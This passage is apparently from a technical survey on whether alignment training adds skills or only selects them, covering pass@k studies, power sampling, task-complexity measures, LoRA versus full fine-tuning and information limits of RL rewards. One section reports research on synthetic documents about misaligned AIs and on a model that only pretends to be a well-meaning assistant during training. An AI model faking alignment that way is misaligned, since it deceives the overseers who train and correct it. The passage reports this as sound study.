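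The location of a change is an odd measure of its depth, though. The output layer of the smaller Llama 2 is a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix with about 131 million weights, as many as a thousand rank-16 adapters for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The experiment therefore limited where the change could happen but hardly limited its size. The remaining gap also doesn't prove that alignment added a skill, because the base model's earlier layers may be able to add three numbers but do so unreliably, which no change to $W$ could fix. An information-theoretic reply to both critical papers instead measures how much information is needed to bring the skill out of the base model.

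### Counting successes over many attempts

Experiments can test whether, as the defender's reply suggests, the base model could already do the task some of the time. Researchers have studied this most closely for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers, usually in mathematics or programming. This training provides no worked solutions, so any new way of reasoning has to come from the model's own attempts.

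The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each one 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 99.4%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises to 30%, but its pass@100 falls to 50%. The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems.

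*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Its mathematics tests compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

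With that many attempts, a model can get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have generated them itself, but they checked this on only two problems.

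Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach. But they make an exception for distillation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they plotted. On their evidence, post-training can therefore add skill if the training data contain reasoning that the model could not have produced.

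### Better sampling in place of training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's better solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from what they call the power distribution. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$, which they set to 4, and rescales, so that probable answers become more probable.

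Lowering the temperature, the standard way to make a model's choices less random, gives different results from the power distribution because it sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose that token A leads to one possible answer with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three possible answers with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, low temperature gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so B is more likely. The power distribution gives A the same weight but B only $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A, which leads to the single most probable answer, is more likely.

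Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly for long texts, so the method approximates it. It writes a stretch of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after that position, and is more likely to keep the new version if the base model assigns it a higher probability. Repeating these steps to produce an average MATH500 answer takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

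With the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On the programming test HumanEval, the sampler scored 57.3% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 53.7%. These results are impressive for a model whose weights never changed, but sampling at low temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH500. The comparison was also easier with a third model, Phi-3.5, because reinforcement learning barely improved its MATH500 accuracy and cut its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Follow-up work has mostly made the method faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 12.6 times, and *Power-SMC* (2026) reports speedups of 7 to 40 times, both with similar accuracy.

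The result hasn't yet carried over to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, but power sampling gave no consistent gain. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The sampler may explain part of the failure on AIME, since 22.4% of its answers there contained no final result, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling.

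Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% alone. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's pauses to check its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

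These solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent comes to about 250 choices in each one. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the changes were to ordinary content words. Using the base model's top choice at the same positions, after the same opening word, gave 14.7% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed which continuation the model ranked highest, not just how much probability it gave its top choice. However, the base model wrote the remaining 96% of each solution and could build effectively on the trained model's choices.

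### Gains that pass@k can hide

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can reason about. A falling pass@k doesn't disprove this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this kind of training normally gives the model only eight or sixteen attempts at each problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise the figure further, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries.

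In an experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

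Defenders of the selection view can answer that 256 failures don't prove inability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable role in reasoning early in reinforcement learning and a clear one by the end, and concludes that training built these behaviours from scratch. The same objection applies here, because a feature that was inactive on the test problems could still have existed in the base model.

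The two sides may be closer than they appear. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length, and training overcomes this by making existing abilities more reliable. For example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Training has added no new kind of step, but the model now solves a problem it almost never solved before. Whether that counts as a new skill depends largely on how one defines skill, and how large an adapter the training needs is a separate question.

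The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection among existing behaviours on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. That seems the most reasonable reading of the results so far. If so, experiments on easy benchmarks will tend to favour the selection view.

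### Documents about how an AI should behave

Alignment may also depend on a different kind of knowledge, namely what a model has read about AI systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI conduct to the training of base models, over 600 times the size of LIMA's training set. Some models received documents portraying aligned AIs, and others received documents portraying misaligned ones. Developers can use the same technique to implant false facts.

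The researchers compared adding the documents throughout training, only during midtraining (here the last 9% of base-model training), and only in the final 1%. In base models, documents about aligned AIs lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour and documents about misaligned AIs raised it. Adding documents late had the largest effect, and the documents about aligned AIs did not notably reduce capability. These base models had not yet been trained as assistants, so the documents were enough to change their behaviour without that training.

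*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) offers a reason why ordinary alignment training might not make up for problems in a model's earlier training data. A model starting post-training might take its role to be a well-meaning assistant or one that only pretends to be. Both characters would give the same answers during training and be rewarded equally, so the earlier data could determine which one the model adopts. This argument is theoretical, but it shows a gap in the idea that alignment only has to select a character, because examples of good answers may not be enough to specify which one.

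The document experiments count against the idea that alignment is only a matter of style and format. They don't refute the selection view, since they too trace an assistant's character to text from before post-training. Their practical value is less certain. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used models from the Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.5 families and found that alignment midtraining could improve an existing post-training process under favourable conditions. Its effects carried over inconsistently to behaviours that the researchers could not demonstrate explicitly, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override them. Most of these results come from one fairly simple test setting, usually with a single training run per condition. If they hold more widely, training values into a model early and with a great deal of text won't protect those values from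 a small later update.

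## The view that the amount of information decides

Zhao and colleagues reject a division that both supporters and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis make, between learning style and learning knowledge or skill. They argue that a model that learns a house style also learns something about its task, and that a model that learns a fact learns to behave as if the fact were true. In their view, the success of fine-tuning depends on the amount and kind of content the model has to learn and on the form of the training text.

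Picking out one of a million equally likely options takes about 20 bits, roughly the same as selecting the assistant character. If a model has information about a million musicians, specifying which of them had the most-streamed song of the year takes no more than that. Adding one such fact would then need about as much information as selecting a new character, while adding 4,000 would need 80,000 bits. Knowledge may seem to need a bigger update than style only because people usually want to add a lot of it at once.

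### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the amount of information into a definition. A task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. In GSM8K, the inputs are school mathematics problems, and an output scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

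$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P} \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solved 90% of the problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a solution. The second definition gives the program free access to a trained model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

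The difference between the two, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, $C(T_\delta)$ is high and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low. They leave style, format and knowledge out of this version.

No algorithm can compute these quantities in general, because they extend Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which is also uncomputable. But any working program sets an upper bound. If someone finds a 5,000-bit program that scores 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. There is no comparable way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$ well, since that would mean searching for short programs that solve the task without any model. It is plausible that these tasks are complex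 without a model, but nobody has measured how complex they are.

### Turning prompts, examples and adapters into programs

In the experiments, each program is a Python script plus a file containing whatever the script needs. The model's weights and the standard software libraries don't count towards the program's length.

For a prompt, the file contains the compressed text. The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses the model's predictions, so a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The script unpacks the prompt, puts it in front of each test question and runs the model.

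For fine-tuning on examples, the file contains the compressed training data. The script unpacks each batch of examples in turn and trains the model on it. This rebuilds the fine-tuned model without storing any of its weights. The program is only as long as the script and the compressed data combined, even if training changes every weight.

For an adapter, the file contains the trained weights at 16 bits each, so a rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 2.1 million bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used a variant, Bayesian-LoRA, that learns during training what rank and numerical precision each matrix needs.

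They applied all these methods to SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and to two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion, using versions saved at the end of the first stage of pretraining. They varied the settings, for example training on anywhere from 8 to 32,768 examples, and kept only the programs that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. Prompts mostly gave the best short programs, training on a subset of the examples gave the best medium-length ones, and adapters gave the best long ones. In this comparison, a thousand training examples, a small adapter and a good prompt, which had looked like separate arguments for the hypothesis, are three ways of searching for a short program.

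### How far a few thousand bits go

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as avoiding commas, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB.

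The two smallest programs are probably mostly overhead. The script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If both programs used prompts, as most of the shortest ones did, the prompts took up only 654 and 288 bits. The smaller prompt would be 36 bytes, or about six English words in plain text.

Overhead also makes the shortest lengths somewhat arbitrary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that measuring with a different programming language changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That number could easily be a few thousand bits, which is negligible for a megabyte program but as large as the smallest programs here.

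Even so, 654 bits is far too little to encode arithmetic, English and problem-solving for a model that lacked them. Nearly all of what Olmo3-32B needed to solve 72% of the problems must have been in its weights already. Higher scores required much larger programs. The team reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one ImageNet photograph. Six more percentage points took about 275 times as many bits, and the largest programs did not improve on that score by much.

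### Program length before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. But the pretrained models needed long programs to reach their best scores: 5 million bits for Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, 25 million for the same model on IFEval, and 50 billion (6.2 GB) for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. After post-training, SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either model's results.

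But the 6.2 GB reflects how the program stored its result, and the task itself needs far less information. Storing 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes about 48 billion bits, so the program behind SmolLM3's best score was apparently a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. The researchers put the whole GSM8K training set at only 30 million bits, so a program less than a thousandth as long could unpack that data, repeat the fine-tuning run and arrive at the same weights.

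The drop after post-training can also be read in more than one way. $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ counts only what a program has to add to $\theta$, and post-training changes $\theta$. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, about 150 GB of text. Anything the model learned from them is now in its weights, so the measure doesn't count it. The program would shorten just as much whether post-training taught an entirely new skill or brought out an old one. The post-training data for both models also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop, and they added translation and e-SNLI, a set of logical inference problems, as a check.

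### Answers to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues had objected that scores keep rising as a model is trained on more examples. The new definition allows for this because it gives each score its own complexity, and higher scores can require far more information. For example, a model might need 4,000 bits to reach 72% and a million to reach 78%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for superficial adaptation because they found no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to qualify. Two people can therefore accept the same curve and still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true. The curve is more useful than the word "superficial" because a developer can read off roughly how much information is needed to reach a given score.

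Their answer to Chen and colleagues is stronger. Chen and colleagues counted something as superficial only if a new output layer could recover it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K and got programs that were longer and less accurate than their own. An output layer the size of the smaller Llama 2's would take 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so the method's failure doesn't show that the task needs a lot of information.

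The same reasoning applies to full-parameter fine-tuning. An earlier compression method reduced the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and its developers took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that would still be 3 billion bits, a hundred times the 30 million bits of the GSM8K training data. Since a model can't learn more from a dataset than the dataset contains, the number of weights that changed is a very poor guide to how much the model learned.

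### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits in another way, by tracking how fast a model's predictions improve during training. Before each training step, they note how many bits the current model would need to encode the next answer. They then subtract the number it needs for an average unseen answer once training is over, and add up the differences:

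$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the $i$-th answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before training on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss per unseen answer.

Suppose two models each need 20 bits per answer before training and 2 bits after training on 100 examples. One drops to 2 bits after five examples, so its total above the final level is $5 \times 18 = 90$ bits. The other improves steadily across all 100 examples, and its total is about 900. Tests before and after training would show no difference between the models, but the first probably had the ability already and needed only a few examples to bring it out, while the second had to learn it.

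Training on random answers gives a total near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions. Learning a format produces a brief early drop in loss that is separate from any slower gain in ability. Donoway and colleagues demonstrate these points with mathematics and toy models. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and reports that when an ability is already present, a few bits in a single example are often enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the number of trained weights, and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models.

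A low bit count is informative only if the improvement is broad, because a single new fact also takes very few bits, and prompting could not elicit that fact from a model that had never seen it.

### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small an adapter can get. Ordinary LoRA can't go below a few million weights on a large model, since even rank 1 needs two long vectors for every matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, splits each frozen matrix $W$ into its main directions, $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, and trains only a few multipliers $v_i$ on fixed random matrices $P_i$:

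$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Many matrices can share the same multipliers, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single number.

Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Overall, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning.

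Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the two kinds of training give the model different things to learn. A worked solution contains a method and a particular wording, layout and order of steps, and supervised training trains the model to reproduce all of these. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, each attempt provides at most one bit of information about what works. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each therefore provide at most 90,000 bits. Training repeatedly reinforces whatever reliably leads to success, while the effects of irrelevant differences between attempts tend to cancel out. So the amount a model has to learn depends on the training signal as well as the task.

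The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much reasoning the 13 numbers added. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list an untrained score of 88.2%, taken from another study, for the same model and benchmark. Training 13 numbers raised that score only to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from how they prompted or graded the untrained model. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full training, which reached 55.2%.

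These models had already been instruction-tuned, and all the tests were in mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same level, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer answers.

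### Why a tone is easier to teach than the news

If only the number of bits mattered, the form of the training text would make no difference. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, starting with two typical uses of fine-tuning. For one of them, teaching tone, they rewrote chatbot conversations in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and sycophantic, and trained a separate model for each tone on 500 to 700 conversations. They then gave all ten models the same new prompt and had another Gemini model match the answers to the tones. It got 96.3% right, compared with an average of 10% for random matching.

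To teach the model news, they trained it on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, a period after its original training data ended. They then asked questions such as what heat index the town of Iba in the Philippines had recorded on 28 April 2024. The trained models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

Both experiments used LoRA, so the gap between their results can't come from a difference between LoRA and full training, even though it seems to fit the rule of thumb. The tasks also differed in much more than whether they taught style or fact. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a tone takes about 5 bits to specify. The articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained on conversations and tested in a conversation, while the news models were trained on articles and tested with exam questions.

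To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues made up facts about real people, places and species, about fictional ones, and about characters for the model to play. For example, they chose at random whether a fictional football referee had given out 317 yellow cards or 305. They kept the training text at about 10,000 characters per fact and used only test questions that a model could answer when the relevant facts were in its prompt. They trained nearly 700 models, again all with LoRA, and gave each one six kinds of test, for a total of about 4,000 experiments.

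As the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, accuracy fell roughly as a power law, even though the amount of training text and the number of passes through it also grew. This fits the view that the amount of information decides. But there was no full-parameter run for comparison, so the results don't show whether the adapters caused the difficulty. The largest settings also had only one run each.

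Numbers were consistently harder to teach than categories, such as which fossils occur near which others. Facts about emotions were at least as easy as categories. When a model got a number wrong, it usually had the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Zhao and colleagues have no explanation for why numbers were harder, but the amount of information may be part of the reason here too. A model can often narrow down a category from the rest of the sentence, but it can infer almost nothing about a three-digit number that way, so it has to store nearly 10 bits exactly.

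The format of the training text made a large difference that the amount of text can't explain. Question-and-answer pairs worked best on almost every test, and encyclopedia articles were among the worst formats, although the amount of text per fact was about the same. Training on question-and-answer pairs even beat training on articles at filling in blanks in articles. In the best cases, models trained on question-and-answer pairs answered direct questions with over 90% accuracy. Some of those questions resembled the training questions, but accuracy stayed high when the researchers rephrased them conversationally. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models struggle to retrieve a fact directly if they learned it in the middle of a long document.

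Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, found a similar effect. They trained models on the same facts through different exercises and measured how much the models retained. Retention was 48% for exercises such as answering questions and filling in blanks, 17% for translating the text, and 20% for converting it into a structured data format. The number of bits in the training data is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

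The comparison between kinds of subject bears most directly on style and knowledge. If teaching a model about itself were fundamentally different from teaching it about the world, facts about its own character should have been easier to learn. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference when they held the other factors constant. The test is imperfect because they could teach character facts only through role-play conversations, but it is good evidence that facts about the world aren't harder to teach just because they are about the world.

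Models struggled to use new facts in reasoning under all conditions. One test question asked how many members of parliament a diplomat in Australia might realistically hope to meet in four years, and the model needed to remember that a particular diplomat had met 107. Models often failed to use a fact this way even when they could state it if asked directly, so an adapter can evidently store a fact that the model cannot yet use in reasoning. Training on worked examples of such reasoning helped more than any other format, but accuracy stayed low, and those models did worse on direct questions. The models in Jan and colleagues' study also did much worse when they had to apply new knowledge in a broader context.

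## How well low-rank adapters match full fine-tuning in alignment training

If LoRA's performance depends on how much information must be learned, a LoRA adapter should match full fine-tuning whenever it can store what the model needs to learn from the training data. Alignment datasets are usually small, so most alignment training should meet that condition. A fair test uses the same model and data for both methods, with a suitable learning rate for each. In September 2025, John Schulman and Thinking Machines published such a test in *LoRA Without Regret*.

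### Supervised training from rank 1 to rank 512

Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks of weights. The team used two datasets, Tulu 3 for following instructions and OpenThoughts3 for step-by-step reasoning, and each run made one pass through its data. For each condition, the team tried a range of learning rates and plotted the lowest loss any of them reached at each step.

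Loss here means log loss, the average of $-\log P$ over all tokens, where $P$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. It avoids the problem of judges who reward style and is precise enough to show small differences. But it measures only how well a model predicts the answers in the dataset, not whether the model's own answers are helpful or safe.

With high-rank adapters, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as with full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first but then fell behind, and the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. The loss still fell after that, but more slowly, which Thinking Machines attributes to the adapter running out of capacity. On a 1-billion-weight model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small differences in either direction may be due to chance.

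Thinking Machines also gives two figures for estimating when an adapter will fill up: networks can store about two bits per weight, according to earlier work, and a typical text dataset takes about one bit per token to memorise. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has about 3 million weights, so it could hold roughly 6 million bits. LIMA's training set of 750,000 tokens would fill about an eighth of that. A rank-256 adapter has 700 million weights, enough for about 1.4 billion tokens.

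These rough estimates may be wrong in either direction. The figure of two bits per weight comes from synthetic data and very long training, so an adapter will hold less in an ordinary run. But a model can learn what is useful in a dataset without memorising it. Thinking Machines says it can't yet predict exactly where LoRA will start to fall behind.

A larger study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), found a small but consistent advantage for full training. The researchers trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, such as customer support. They compared rank-64 LoRA with full training at two batch sizes. Full training had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, even though they tried five learning rates for LoRA and only four for full training.

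The differences were tiny, though. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full training. With standard settings, the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. (A nat is the unit of log loss when using natural logarithms.) A gap of 0.003 nats means the fully trained model gave the correct token a probability about 0.3% higher, for example 50.15% instead of 50%. O'Neill and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 grade the answers of many of these models. For a given model, dataset and method, lower loss generally went with better grades. That doesn't show how much a 0.003-nat gap between two methods matters, but a user probably wouldn't notice a gap that small.

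They also varied the rank on two of the models. Rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats worse than rank 64, while rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats at best. They used the same learning rate for every rank, so some of the gap at low rank may come from an unsuitable learning rate rather than too little adapter capacity.

### The choice of layers and batch size

An adapter's placement matters as well as its capacity. Besides attention, each layer of these models has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and contains most of the weights. Hu and colleagues recommended adapters for the attention matrices only, and many later researchers followed them. Thinking Machines found that this works badly. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although both adapters had about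 250 million weights. Adapting both parts worked no better than adapting the feed-forward part alone.

The same weakness appeared in the mixture-of-experts model, on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines suggests an explanation. When a model trains on one token, the effect on its prediction of another depends on how well the two tokens' gradients align, as measured by their dot product. Layers with the most weights contribute most to that product. Adapters on every layer roughly preserve it, so training starts out much as full fine-tuning does, but attention-only adapters leave most of it out. LoRA may therefore have lagged in some older studies only because the adapters were in the wrong place.

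LoRA also does worse than full fine-tuning when the batch size, the number of examples averaged over for each update, is large. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's disadvantage grew with the batch size, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines thinks this happens because LoRA trains a product of two matrices, which responds to gradients differently from a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, and at a batch size of 32 the gap was small and shrinking. The disadvantage therefore mostly affects developers who want large batches to spread the work over many processors.

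### One bit per episode

In a reinforcement learning experiment by Thinking Machines, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, which gives the adapter very little capacity. It also did so over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, rewarding correct answers. They avoided Qwen for this experiment because its pretraining included data meant to improve its math, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

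A larger experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and DeepMath, a bigger and harder set of problems. With the best learning rate for each, adapters of different ranks and full training improved at nearly the same pace and scored similarly on AIME competition problems. Under both methods, the model began to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and backtracked. Hugging Face reports in the documentation for its TRL training software that it reproduced the main result on SmolLM3. Over 500 steps, the average training reward with a rank-1 adapter matched that of full training. This supports the finding on another model, but training reward doesn't measure performance on new problems.

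Thinking Machines had expected this result because of how little information the reward provides. The experiments used a policy-gradient method, in which the model writes a solution $\tau$, a program scores it, and training moves the weights in the direction

$$G = \mathrm{Adv} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the solution more probable. $\mathrm{Adv}$, the advantage, is the solution's reward minus the average reward for the model's attempts at the same problem. The step makes the solution more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

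The gradient has one entry for every trained weight, so it looks as if each update teaches the model a great deal. But the model wrote the solution itself, and one can compute the gradient without knowing whether the solution is right. Only the advantage depends on the reward. If $R$ is the unknown rule that decides the reward, then the information that an update can carry about $R$ is limited by the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable it is:

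$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}) \le \log_2 B$$

Here $B$ is the number of different values the advantage can take. If an attempt is either right or wrong, each episode (one attempt and its reward) provides at most about one bit. The averaging does not raise this limit, because the results of 32 attempts contain at most 32 bits.

In the MATH experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million weights, almost ten times that number, and each weight can store more than one bit. Supervised training on a written solution provides roughly one bit per token, so a solution thousands of tokens long would provide over a thousand times as much information as the reward for one attempt.

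Thinking Machines extends the argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. Its training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question. That is about 5.3 million episodes, which provide at most 5.3 million bits of information. The company predicts that a low-rank adapter could achieve the same results, but it did not test this.

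The argument applies to training with one reward at the end of each episode, and Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy-gradient methods. Other kinds of reinforcement learning may get more information from each episode. For instance, a system that also learns to predict how its environment will respond gets information from everything it observes. A reward with many possible values can also carry more information, which matters for alignment because another model often gives each answer a graded score. With 256 distinguishable scores, the limit would be eight bits per episode. The MATH experiment would then provide up to 2.6 million bits, which would still fit in the rank-1 adapter at two bits per weight.

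A model can learn far less than the limit. If it gets one attempt in ten right, each result carries about 0.47 bits, and if it never succeeds, the rewards are always the same and it learns nothing. The limit also doesn't measure what an adapter can express. An adapter with room for 320,000 bits might still be unable to produce the required behaviour with a rank-1 change to each matrix, or training might fail to find that change. The parity at rank 1 is therefore an experimental finding, and most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics tasks.

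### Smaller updates and sparser ones

The experiments in which Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers suggest that the limit of one bit per attempt is much higher than what the model needs. In their harder tests, the model made eight attempts at each of 8,523 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards could provide about 200,000 bits. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each can hold only 208 bits, about a thousandth of that, yet training them achieved two thirds of the gain from full training.

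How small the update can be depends on the model. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | A few hundred parameters | About 100,000 parameters | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 (196) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
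| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 (196) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

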